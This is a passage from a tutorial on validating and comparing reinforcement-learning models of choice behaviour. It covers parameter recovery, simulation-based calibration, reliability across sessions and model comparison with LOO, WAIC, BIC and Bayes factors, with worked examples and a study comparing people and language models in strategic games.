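1. Choose a group mean and standard deviation for each parameter, and draw as many agents as the study will have.
2. Simulate each agent's choices in the same task, with the same payoffs and the same number of rounds.
3. Fit the simulated choices with the code, priors and sampler settings planned for the real data.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values.

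As an example of the second step, an agent has α = 0.3 and β = 3, and option A pays 1 on 80% of rounds. Both values start at 0, so the probability of choosing A is 0.50. The computer draws 0.42 at random from between 0 and 1, which is below 0.50, so the agent picks A. The next number, 0.61, is below 0.80, so A pays and Q_A rises to 0.30. The probability of choosing A is now 0.71. The next number, 0.85, is above that, so the agent picks B.

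The true values in the first step should resemble those of real agents. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins advise matching them to the range of values fitted to the data or reported in earlier studies, and using a wide range only for a new model. They simulated the delta rule with softmax 1,000 times with different parameters. Fitting recovered both parameters fairly well overall, but it estimated β poorly when the true β was very small or very large, and it estimated α less well for those same agents. Poor recovery can mean that the experiment is too weak for the model, or that the code has a bug, a cause Wilson and Collins consider fairly likely.

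### Bias, coverage and trade-offs

Most researchers summarise recovery with the correlation between true and estimated values, but this correlation depends on how widely they spread the true values. In the running example, each agent's estimate on the probit scale has a standard error of 0.6. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.45. Drawing α evenly between 0 and 1 gives the true values a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, which raises the correlation to 0.86 even though each estimate is no more precise.

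A high correlation can also hide bias. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting estimates against true values, which shows bias and any range of values where recovery fails. They also recommend correlating the estimated parameters with each other. If a researcher drew α and β independently but the estimates have a correlation of −0.5, the two parameters trade off in the fit.

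The credible intervals from a Bayesian fit also need checking, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. With 100 simulated agents, chance typically moves the number that do by about two, so a count of 85 would point to a problem. Hierarchical intervals have this coverage only on average across the group. In the running example, the interval for an agent whose true value is two group standard deviations above the mean contains that value only about 65% of the time, because shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the mean. Researchers interested in unusual patients should simulate such patients specifically.

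### Recovery at human parameter values

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 agents playing 300 rounds of their four-option task, with group means and standard deviations set to their human estimates.

| Group parameter | True value | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of β | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.134 to 0.208 |
| Standard deviation of β | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.038 to 0.071 |
| Mean of φ | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.831 to 0.914 |
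| Standard deviation of φ | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.741 to 0.987 |
| Mean of κ | 5.450 | 5.412 | 4.893 to 5.951 |
| Standard deviation of κ | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.214 to 0.352 |

The estimates are close to the true values, and every interval contains its true value. However, six intervals are too few to estimate coverage well. If the intervals were independent and each had only an 80% chance of containing its true value, all six would still do so in about a quarter of simulations.

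Two of the intervals also have odd widths. Even if the researchers had known every agent's φ exactly, the 90% interval for the mean from 100 agents with a standard deviation of 0.85 would be about 0.28 wide, but the interval in the table is 0.08 wide. The interval for the mean of β is more than twice as wide as the one implied by the fit to 31 real people, even though those people provided less data. The table is therefore better evidence for the point estimates than for the intervals.

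The simulation covers only agents that resemble people. The language models had 15 runs each, and their estimated mean φ ranged from −10.5 to −2.5. With 15 runs, the prior on the group spread matters more, and an agent that strongly avoids uncertain options makes different choices from one that seeks them. A suitable test would repeatedly simulate 15 runs with the parameters estimated for each language model and count how often the intervals contain the true values. The table also omits individual agents' parameters.

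The simulated agents also followed the fitted model exactly, including its fixed values for reward noise and drift. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to algorithms that do not follow it, including upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. UCB's estimated φ was 1.4 in the two-option task but −10 in the four-option task, probably because UCB ignores drift. Its bonus for a neglected option grows slowly, while the uncertainty in the fitted model grows quickly, so the algorithm's neglect of old options looks like avoidance of uncertainty.

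### Simulation-based calibration

A systematic way to test the computation is simulation-based calibration, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced. Researchers repeat the following steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the priors.
2. Simulate a data set with those parameters.
3. Fit the same model, with the same priors, to the simulated data.
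4. For each parameter, count how many posterior draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank.

Suppose the true α is 0.30 and nine posterior draws are 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.60. Three draws lie below 0.30, so the true value has rank 3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Given the data, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. A histogram of the ranks over many repetitions should therefore be flat.

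A histogram of the ranks with peaks at both ends means the posteriors are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the reported standard deviations were half the correct size, about 41% of the ranks would fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the scale. A slope means the estimates are biased. The ranks are evenly spread only if the draws are nearly independent, which is a good reason to thin the chains here.

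A program can pass calibration even when the parameters cannot be recovered. In the model with both β and ρ, the choices determine only the product of the two, so neither can be recovered separately. The correct posterior for each is wide, and a program that computes it correctly passes calibration. Passing calibration also does not show that the model suits real agents, because the same model generates all the data.

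The check can also miss errors. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would give flat histograms for every parameter. Researchers can catch this by also ranking the log likelihood, which would be higher at the true parameters than at most draws from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantities to rank affects which errors the check detects. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) covers quantities that researchers calculate after the fit. If someone left σ out of the formula for the mean learning rate, the histograms for μ and σ would stay flat, but the reported mean would be wrong.

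With 64 unknowns, a test at the 5% level would flag about three of the 64 histograms even if every parameter were well calibrated. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, list this problem and the difficulty of examining interactions between parameters among the drawbacks of rank-based checks. They propose training a classifier instead of using the rank test, and calculating the size of the miscalibration from the classifier's accuracy.

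### Prior predictive checks

A prior predictive check uses the first two steps of calibration and stops before fitting. The researcher draws groups from the priors, simulates their choices, and checks whether the behaviour is plausible. Judging behaviour is easier than judging a prior on an unfamiliar scale.

Jahfari and Theeuwes's prior puts 95% of its probability on a median β above 5. Once an agent has learned the values of options that are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, it picks the better one 95% of the time with β = 5 and practically always with β = 50. In nearly all groups simulated from this prior, the typical member would therefore rarely err after learning. People do much worse. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, found that people picked the better picture on about 70% of rounds when each pair appeared 20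 times and the better picture was rewarded 70% or 80% of the time.

Researchers should compare the simulations with earlier studies or general knowledge. If they adjust the priors until the simulations match the data they are about to fit, they use the same data twice.

### Posterior predictive checks

After fitting, the researcher takes one row of posterior draws, simulates every agent's choices with those parameters, and calculates a statistic such as the share of correct choices. Repeating this for a few hundred rows gives a range of predictions to compare with the value in the real data.

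Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin argued in 2017 that researchers should reject a model if its simulations don't produce the behaviour that the study set out to explain, even if it fits better than the other candidates. Comparing models by fit identifies the best candidate, but that candidate may still be unable to produce the behaviour. Wilson and Collins similarly prefer to distinguish models by qualitative patterns in behaviour where possible.

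The simulated agent has to make its own choices for this test to work. Suppose a person picks the better of two options on 90% of rounds, independently each time. They repeat their last choice 82% of the time. A model that ignores rewards and repeats the last choice with probability 0.82 gives the person's choices an average probability of about 0.70, well above the 0.50 of random guessing. But when the same model generates its own choices, it picks the better option only half the time, because it never learns. Predicting each choice from the person's real history hides this failure, because that history reflects the person's learning.

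The rates of staying after a win and switching after a loss are useful statistics because simple models predict very different values for them. The table gives the chance of repeating a choice when both options had a value of 0.5 beforehand, with α = 0.3, β = 3 and κ = 0.9 in the models that use them.

| Model | Repeats after a win | Repeats after no win |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
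| Repeat after a win, switch otherwise, 10% random choices | 95% | 5% |
| Delta rule | 61% | 39% |
| Perseveration only | 71% | 71% |
| Delta rule and perseveration | 79% | 61% |

In real data the options rarely have equal values, so a researcher cannot identify the model from these percentages alone. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent using the plain delta rule still repeats the better choice 75% of the time after a loss. A high rate of staying after losses is evidence for perseveration only if it exceeds the rate in simulations from the fitted model without κ.

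Learning curves, which plot the share of correct choices by round, can show that a model learns too slowly or settles at the wrong level. In a task with reversals, plotting the curve from the moment of each reversal shows whether the model recovers at the right speed. The researcher should also check individual agents. If each agent switches abruptly to the better option at a different time, the group average still rises smoothly, and a model of gradual learning can match that average even though no agent learned gradually.

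A model can pass these checks and still misdescribe the process. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), 103 people learned which robots to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. Eight robots appeared 30 times each, and every type that required a press had a counterpart that did not. The best model matched the learning curves and each person's share of key presses in all four sessions. But from the second session on, many people seemed to work out the answers by elimination, and several mentioned something like this in their feedback. The model fit this change because its estimates of reward and punishment sensitivity almost tripled.

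### Reliability across sessions

If a learning rate describes a person, it should be similar when the person repeats the task. Researchers usually measure this with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from stable differences between people. An ICC of 1 means all of the variance comes from these differences, and an ICC of 0 means one session's estimate doesn't help predict the next.

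Unreliable parameter estimates weaken any correlation with symptoms or brain activity, as Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022) point out in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*. If a learning rate has a reliability of 0.4 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears on average as 0.30.

Schaaf and colleagues tested people online twice, five weeks apart. One sample of 69 chose between pairs of pictures for 160 rounds, and another of 47 did 250 rounds of a task with reversals. Schaaf and colleagues also simulated 100 agents whose parameters stayed the same in both sessions. The table gives the ICCs from hierarchical fits of a model that has separate learning rates for gains and losses and also updates the value of the unchosen option.

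| Task | Parameter | Simulated stable agents | People, sessions fitted separately | People, sessions fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture pairs | Learning rate for gains | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Picture pairs | Learning rate for losses | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Picture pairs | β | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Reversals | Learning rate for gains | 0.72 | about 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reversals | Learning rate for losses | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
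| Reversals | β | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

So the task and the fitting method could have detected stable parameters, but people's learning rates were far less stable than the simulated agents'. The same people's scores on personality scales had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93.

*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) found better results over two weeks. Fifty healthy adults played 200 rounds with four options whose chances of a win and of a loss drifted separately. The estimates below come from the 47 people whose data gave clear posteriors.

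| Parameter | Sessions fitted separately (ICC) | Sessions fitted together (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning rate | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Punishment learning rate | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Lapse rate | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The interval for the reliability of reward sensitivity in the separate fits ran from 0.26 to 0.70, so a study of this size can hardly distinguish poor reliability from good. Simulations also recovered the lapse rate poorly, partly because it barely varied between people.

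Other studies mostly fall between these two. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, the ICCs for value-guided and uncertainty-guided exploration over six weeks were about 0.5 in two bandit tasks, but only 0.11 and 0.30 in a third. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, in which people played many short runs, reports 0.53 for the learning rate from losses and 0.23 for the learning rate from wins.

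### What hierarchical fitting does to reliability

Even if people's true parameters do not change, separate estimates from two sessions have a correlation of only 0.09/0.45 = 0.20 when the group standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.6. Shrinkage leaves this correlation unchanged if everyone's data are equally good, as it did the correlation with the true values, but it helps when some people's data are weaker than others' or when separate fits produce extreme values. In the picture task, the ICC of β rose from 0.08 with maximum likelihood to 0.42 with hierarchical fitting in a simpler model that did not update the unchosen option.

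A joint model goes further. It treats each person's two values as a pair from a group distribution and estimates the correlation between them:

(a_i1, a_i2) ~ Normal with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation R

R is the correlation between the underlying values in the two sessions, after allowing for noise in the estimates. In the example it would be close to 1 given enough people, indicating that the parameter is stable. The 0.20 measures how well an estimate from one session predicts an estimate from the next. A clinician who tests a patient once has only the noisy estimate, so a high R from a joint model does not make that single test precise.

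Researchers should read R directly from the model. Correlating each person's two estimates from the joint fit gives too high a value, as Mkrtchian and colleagues explain. The joint model uses each session to inform the other, which pulls the estimates together.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 from point estimates and 0.64 from joint models. But in a task measuring bias towards the more often rewarded response, three of the four parameters had a reliability of about zero with either method. Schaaf and colleagues likewise saw little gain from joint fitting in people, although the same method gave correlations above 0.98 for simulated agents with stable parameters. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational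 and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* retested 57 people and used a joint model to estimate reliability, which was −0.45 for the punishment learning rate and 0.4 to 0.77 for the other parameters.

### Why good recovery does not guarantee reliability

If people's parameters did not change and the estimation errors in the two sessions were independent, the correlation between sessions would be about the square of the recovery correlation. A recovery correlation of 0.91 would then imply a reliability of about 0.83. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* reports a parameter with a recovery correlation of 0.91, but its intraclass correlation (ICC) in 49 retested people was 0.48. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, simulations distinguished the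 candidate models well, but most of the winning model's parameters had ICCs below 0.5.

One reason is that people's parameters may change over time, unlike those of simulated agents. Schaaf and colleagues found that stress and happiness explained part of the change within people. Practice can also lower the ICC. In the first experiment by Zorowitz and colleagues, accuracy was 85% on the first day and close to perfect afterwards. When nearly everyone performs perfectly, there is little variance between people, so the ICC falls.

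Zorowitz and colleagues then redesigned the task for a new sample of 110 people. They used 24 robots that appeared only 8 to 12 times each, and they removed the pairing that let people work out answers by elimination. The average correlation between sessions rose from 0.40 to 0.85 for the reward learning rate and from 0.40 to 0.71 for the tendency to act when a reward is available. The model fits the sessions together, so these figures are comparable with the right-hand column for Mkrtchian and colleagues.

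Reliable estimates can also be wrong. If α and β trade off in the same way in both sessions, the same error appears twice and raises the correlation between sessions without making the estimates more accurate. This may be why the stable simulated agents of Schaaf and colleagues had higher correlations between sessions than expected from how well their parameters were recovered.

Group averages can be stable when individual estimates are not. In *Behavioral, computational and self-reported measures of reward and punishment sensitivity*, Vrizzi, Najar and colleagues (2025) found that averages across people replicated remarkably well, while reliability for individuals was "surprisingly low". Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict that person's choices two weeks later. The model gave those choices an average probability of 42%, which was higher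 than it gave them using other people's parameters and higher than the 25% expected by chance. But the mean of the group distribution from the first session predicted the choices about as well.

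## Choosing between candidate models

Predicting unseen choices, as Mkrtchian and colleagues did between sessions, is also the usual way to compare models, because adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to the choices used to estimate them. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly because it lists what the agent did, but predicts nothing about the next choice.

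The best fit to the three choices in the earlier example, α = 1 with an arbitrarily large β, has the same problem on a small scale. If option B gave a reward of 1 in the third round, the fitted model predicts B again with near certainty. If the agent then returns to A, the log probability of that choice is a very large negative number, compared with −0.69 under random choice.

### Expected log predictive density

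Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, measure prediction by the expected log predictive density (elpd). It is the log of the probability that the fitted model gives to a new observation, averaged over the observations that could occur and summed over as many of them as the data set contains. Researchers rarely have new data, so they estimate elpd by leaving out each choice in turn:

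elpd ≈ Σ_i log p(y_i | y_−i)

Here y_i is choice i and y_−i is all the other data. The probability is an average over the posterior given the other data. For choices, each term is at most 0, so elpd is negative and values closer to 0 are better. Many papers instead report the leave-one-out information criterion, LOOIC = −2 × elpd, for which lower is better. A difference of 10 in LOOIC is a difference of 5 in elpd.

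Refitting the model without each choice in turn would take far too long with thousands of choices. Importance sampling instead reuses the draws from the full posterior and weights each draw by 1/p, where p is the probability of the left-out choice under that draw. The weights correct for the fact that the full posterior was fitted to the left-out choice too, which makes parameter values that predict it well more probable.

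Suppose there are only two draws, and a choice has probability 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. The plain average is 0.70. The weights are 1.11 and 2, so the weighted average is 0.64, a little lower because the choice no longer helps to set the parameters. If a third draw gives the choice a probability of 0.01, its weight is 100, about 97% of the total, and the estimate falls to 0.03. Another run of the sampler might not produce this draw, so the estimate depends on luck.

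Vehtari and colleagues stabilise the estimate with Pareto smoothing. Their program fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. The shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. If k is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the variance is infinite, but *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that the estimates still converge at a useful speed. Above 0.7, the researcher should refit the model without that choice. If many choices have a high k, it takes less computation to split the data into about ten parts and refit the model once without each part.

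A high k also means that the choice is surprising under the model. In a bandit task, the choice might be a careless button press by an agent who otherwise always picks the better option, in which case a lapse term could help.

Newer tests support the threshold of 0.7. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran each method 100 times on 37 combinations of models and data sets. They conclude that researchers can trust the Pareto-smoothed total only if every k is below 0.7. Errors in this total tend to make a model look better than it is, whereas refitting tends to make it look slightly worse. Vehtari and Bockting also found that the usual estimate of the total's error is too low, because it treats the errors for different choices as independent although they all come from the same draws.

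WAIC, an older score, takes the log probability of the data used to fit the model and subtracts a penalty equal to the sum, over all choices, of the posterior variance of each choice's log probability. Vehtari and colleagues found that it agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation in large samples but is less robust when priors are weak or a few observations are influential. They consider it unreliable if the variance for any choice exceeds 0.4.

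To compare two models, researchers subtract one model's elpd term from the other's for each choice and add up the differences. If the n differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the total is s√n.

### Leaving out a choice or leaving out an agent

Leaving out one choice measures how well the model predicts another choice by an agent whose other choices are in the data. In a learning task, this is not a forecast, because each choice and its reward change the values behind every later choice. If the researcher leaves out choice 40 of 150, the likelihood loses one term, but the model still needs that choice and its reward to calculate the values from round 41 onwards. The prediction for round 40 also depends on parameters estimated partly from rounds 41 to 150, which show how the agent reacted to round 40. Researchers who want a forecast can fit the early rounds and predict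 the later ones, carrying the learned values forward.

Leaving out one agent instead measures how well the model predicts somebody new. The remaining data contain no information about this agent's α and β, so the prediction averages over the group distribution estimated from the other agents. For example, suppose the others suggest that half of all agents have α = 0.3 and half have α = 0.9, with β = 3 for everyone. The three-choice record has likelihoods of 0.124 and 0.203 under these values, so its probability for a new agent is 0.164, and the log of that is −1.81. The average must use the likelihood of the whole record, because averaging each choice separately would allow the same agent to be a slow learner in one round and a fast learner in the next.

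The two scores can favour different models. After 300 choices, an agent's own record largely determines its parameter estimates, so a badly specified group distribution hardly affects the prediction of choice 301. A new agent has no record, so its predicted parameters come entirely from the group distribution. This may partly explain why WAIC, which approximates leaving out one choice, did not reliably distinguish one shared group distribution from separate ones in simulations by Valton and colleagues. Researchers who want to generalise to new patients should leave out whole patients.

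Importance sampling often fails when a whole agent is left out. The posterior for an agent's parameters is narrow when its record is in the data, but as wide as the group distribution when it isn't. If two draws differ by 5 in the log likelihood of the record, their weights differ by a factor of about 150. Vehtari and Bockting recommend averaging over the agent's own parameters before calculating the weights, so that the weights depend only on the group parameters. It is simpler to refit the model about ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the agents each time.

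### BIC and Bayes factors

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids held-out data by charging a price for each parameter:

BIC = m · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here m is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting values. A lower BIC is better. With 150 choices, each additional parameter adds 5 points, so a perseveration parameter has to raise the log likelihood by more than 2.5 to lower the BIC. BIC is easy to calculate for agents fitted one at a time, but it works poorly for hierarchical models because their number of parameters is unclear. Thirty learning rates behave like one parameter if σ is close to 0 and like thirty if σ is large.

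BIC approximates the model evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The ratio of two models' evidences is the Bayes factor. For the three choices, a learning model with β = 3 and a prior that gives equal weight to α = 0.3 and α = 0.9 has an evidence of 0.164. Random choice has an evidence of 0.125, so the Bayes factor is 1.3 in favour of learning. This is the same calculation as for the new agent above, except that the researcher's prior replaces the distribution learned from other agents. If the prior gives 80% to α = 0.3, the Bayes factor drops to 1.1.

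Bayes factors remain sensitive to the prior even with more data. If a researcher makes a flat prior ten times wider and the data rule out all the added values, the model's evidence falls to a tenth, even though the posterior hardly changes. Leave-one-out scores depend on the prior only through the posterior, so they hardly change either. Bayes factors are therefore a reasonable choice when the priors express the researcher's beliefs, but a poor one when the priors are wide by convention.

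### When agents may follow different models

To compare models across a group of agents, researchers used to multiply the agents' Bayes factors. The advice-taking study *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* objects that this method assumes a single model generated everybody's data. The method also lets one unusual agent strongly influence the result. If 19 agents each favour model A by 3 to 1 and the twentieth favours model B with a natural log Bayes factor of 25, the product favours B by about 60 to 1.

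Stephan and colleagues introduced a random-effects method in 2009 that allows each agent to follow a different model and estimates how common each model is. Suppose the data clearly assign 14 of 20 agents to model A and 6 to model B. With a flat prior, the estimated frequency of A is 68%. The exceedance probability, which the software toolbox *VBA* defines as the probability that a model is more frequent than all the others, is 96%. Reading this figure as the share of agents that follow A would greatly overstate that share.

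Rigoux and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a split like this could also arise if both models were equally common. The probability of equal frequencies, given the data, is the Bayesian omnibus risk. In the example it is 44%. The protected exceedance probability takes it into account:

protected value = exceedance probability × (1 − risk) + risk / number of models

For model A this gives 0.96 × 0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.76, which is much less impressive than 96%.

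The usual procedure fits every model to every agent before counting how many agents follow each model, so agents that follow model B distort the group mean and spread of model A. Piray and colleagues' 2019 method estimates the parameters and the model frequencies together, weighting each agent by the probability that it follows the model in question. An agent with a 90% probability of following the delta rule has a weight of 0.9 in the delta rule's group distribution. The method updates the weights, group distributions and frequencies until they stop changing. It uses approximations instead of full sampling, so it estimates the uncertainty in σ less exactly.

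### Model recovery

Before relying on these scores, researchers can test whether the scores identify the right model when it is known. They simulate agents from each candidate, fit every candidate to each simulated data set, and count how often each one scores best. These counts form a confusion matrix, with a row for each model that generated data and a column for each model that scored best. Ideally, every data set falls on the diagonal, where the two models are the same.

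Wilson and Collins simulated each of their five bandit models 100 times, fitted all five models to each simulated dataset and compared them by BIC. When the simulated agents chose noisily, the random-choice model always had the best BIC on its own data, but the most complex model, which combines the delta rule with a choice kernel, did so only 30% of the time. Raising the inverse temperatures by 1 made the models much easier to distinguish. The simulated parameters should therefore match those of the real agents, as in parameter recovery.

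Someone with real data needs the reverse probability, that a model generated the data given that it fitted best. Wilson and Collins call the table of these probabilities the inversion matrix. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a win for the random-choice model means only a 54% probability that it generated the data. This implies that random choice won on about a fifth of the data sets generated by the other four models. A win for the most complex model means a 97% probability that it generated the data. The asymmetry arises because BIC penalizes extra parameters. The penalty often makes a simpler model win when a more complex one generated the data, but a complex model's win despite the penalty is strong evidence for that model.

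### People and language models in two strategic games

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used model comparison to study how deeply an agent reasons about its opponent. They compared 251 people with 2,099 language model agents in two games.

In the inspection game, the agent plays an employee who works or shirks in each of 150 rounds, while a computer employer decides whether to inspect. Working is better if the employer inspects, and shirking is better if it does not. Sohail and colleagues tested 67 people and 399 language model agents, some of which got a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing. They fitted four models to each group hierarchically in JAGS:

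- The mixed-equilibrium reference gives each agent a fixed probability of working and involves no learning.
- Reinforcement learning applies the delta rule to the agent's own payoffs and ignores the opponent.
- Fictitious play applies the delta rule to the probability that the employer will not inspect, and the agent responds to that belief.
- Influence play adds a term for how the agent's own choice will change the employer's behaviour.

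Suppose an agent believes there is a 50% chance that the employer will not inspect. The agent works, and the employer does not inspect. With a learning rate of 0.3, fictitious play raises the belief to 65%. Influence play with a weight of 0.1 on the additional term raises it to 73%, because an employer who has seen the agent work has less reason to inspect next time.

The table shows the model with the best LOOIC for each group. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the choices, calculated from the LOOIC and the number of choices. The last column gives the number of statistics, out of three (the rates of working and switching, and the mean payoff), that simulations from the winning model reproduced to within 0.05.

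| Group | Agents | Winning model | Lead over the reference in elpd (standard error) | Typical probability per choice | Statistics reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67 | Influence play | 60.0 (25.6) | 0.54 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | None beat the reference | – | – | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to predict | 50 | Influence play | 1,269.5 (51.2) | 0.69 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | Reinforcement learning | 99.5 (25.1) | 0.95 | 0 |
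| DeepSeek, asked to predict | 50 | Fictitious play | 2,306.8 (47.7) | 0.70 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | Reinforcement learning | 147.7 (29.0) | 0.84 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | 50 | Influence play | 721.1 (34.1) | 0.56 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | Influence play | 1,152.6 (39.8) | 0.57 | 2 |

For people, influence play had a LOOIC of 12,236, or an elpd of −6,118. Over about 10,050 choices, this is −0.609 per choice. The model therefore gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of 0.544, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The reference model's elpd is 60 lower, which gives a probability of 0.541. Of the 848 points of elpd that influence play gains over guessing, 788 come from fitting how often each person works and 60 from learning and reasoning about the opponent.

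That lead is 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that people's choices depend on the history of the game. However, the standard error treats the choices as independent, and they come from only 67 people. Evidence that people think about their own effect on the employer would have to come from the margin over fictitious play, which lacks only the term for that effect, rather than from the lead over the no-learning reference.

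In people, the parameters behaved as the theory predicts. People who put more weight on influence switched more and earned more, and those with higher learning rates followed the employer's last move more closely. These relationships were weaker and only partly present in the language model groups.

The typical probability measures how predictable the agent is as much as how good the model is, and one of the worst models in the table has the highest value. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never switched, so any model that gives a high probability to repeating a choice predicts its choices well. When the fitted reinforcement learning model made its own choices, however, it worked 66% of the time. Wilson and Collins describe a similar case, in which a model gave a higher average probability to choices from a different, less noisy agent than to choices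 from its own simulations.

The prompt also affects how to interpret a candidate model's win. Agents that predict the employer's move and then choose based on that prediction are following the steps of fictitious play, so belief-based models had an advantage in those groups. Influence play won for Gemini with this prompt, yet Gemini's predictions of the employer were worse than chance. Each language model also saw only the last ten rounds. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 puts about a third of its weight on rounds older than that, so a fitted rate that low could not literally describe these agents.

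Sohail and colleagues first fitted the language models with the same wide priors as for people, but the group-level estimates were unstable, which they attribute to the runs behaving almost identically. They then replaced the flat prior on the group means with a weakly informative one centred on 0.5 and left the prior on the spread unchanged. Learning models can still be compared fairly within a group, because they all use the same new prior. Parameter values are harder to compare between people and language models, since part of any difference could come from the priors.

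The other game was rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents of three levels of sophistication, for 40 rounds each. People faced all three opponents, but each language model run faced only one, so Sohail and colleagues joined three runs into one artificial participant. They fitted the candidate models to each participant by maximum likelihood and compared them with random-effects model selection. The best model for people and for DeepSeek was CHASE, which has five parameters and in which the agent keeps updating its belief about how deeply the opponent reasons. The best model for DeepSeek with the prediction prompt was fictitious play, and the best for GPT-5 was ToMk, a three-parameter model that adjusts the agent's confidence in each level of reasoning by a simpler rule. Each selected model had a protected exceedance probability of 0.99 or 1.00.

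### Weak winners and different winners

A comparison identifies the best of the models the researcher thought of. If all of them are weak, the winner may still be useful, but its parameters describe only a small part of the behaviour, as with people in the inspection game. Researchers should therefore report the winner's score alongside the scores of guessing and a model without learning.

A low score does not prove that a better model exists, because some behaviour is random. If an agent plays the equilibrium strategy in the inspection game, which is to work at random half the time, no model could predict its choices better than chance. One way to estimate the best achievable score is to compare the model with a very flexible predictor. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) does this with Centaur, a model of human behaviour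 across many psychology experiments. If Centaur predicts no better than a small model, there may be little left to explain.

When different models fit different groups best, the groups' parameters can't be compared directly because the same parameter can have different meanings. A learning rate in reinforcement learning describes how fast an agent learns about its own payoffs, while in fictitious play it describes how fast the agent learns about its opponent. The difference between the groups' best-fitting models may also be smaller than it looks. For GPT-5 in rock-paper-scissors, CHASE had about the same likelihood as ToMk but a worse BIC because it has two more parameters, which add a penalty of 9.6 points with 120 choices per agent.

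Sohail and colleagues therefore used CHASE to compare GPT-5's beliefs about its opponents with people's. Using one model for both groups is a sensible compromise when it fits each group nearly as well as that group's best-fitting model. The comparison would not have worked for DeepSeek with the prediction prompt, because its CHASE fits showed almost no adaptive beliefs.

Two groups can also differ when the same model fits both best. CHASE was the best model for both people and DeepSeek, but 80 of the 184 people had the highest estimated depth of reasoning, compared with fewer than 2% of DeepSeek's artificial participants. DeepSeek's results also worsened much faster than people's as the opponents became more sophisticated.

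### Candidate models written by language models

A model comparison can only find the best of the models it includes, so some researchers now use language models to write more candidates. In GeCCo, a method by Rmus and colleagues, a language model reads a description of the task and some participants' data, then writes three cognitive models as Python functions. The program fits these to other participants' data and shows the language model the code of the best one so far before it writes three more. After ten rounds, the best candidate is compared with the best published model on data from a third set of participants.

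One test used a two-option bandit in which people also saw the reward they would have received from the other option. The published model had four learning rates, an inverse temperature and a perseveration parameter. Its mean BIC was 85.2, compared with 78.0 for the best generated model, which had an exceedance probability of 0.97. The generated model keeps a separate value for outcomes the person missed out on, lets the value of the unchosen option fade, and has no perseveration parameter. Forgetting and perseveration can produce similar choices, so this result alone does not show which of the two people show. Across four data sets from different kinds of task, the generated models matched or beat the published ones.

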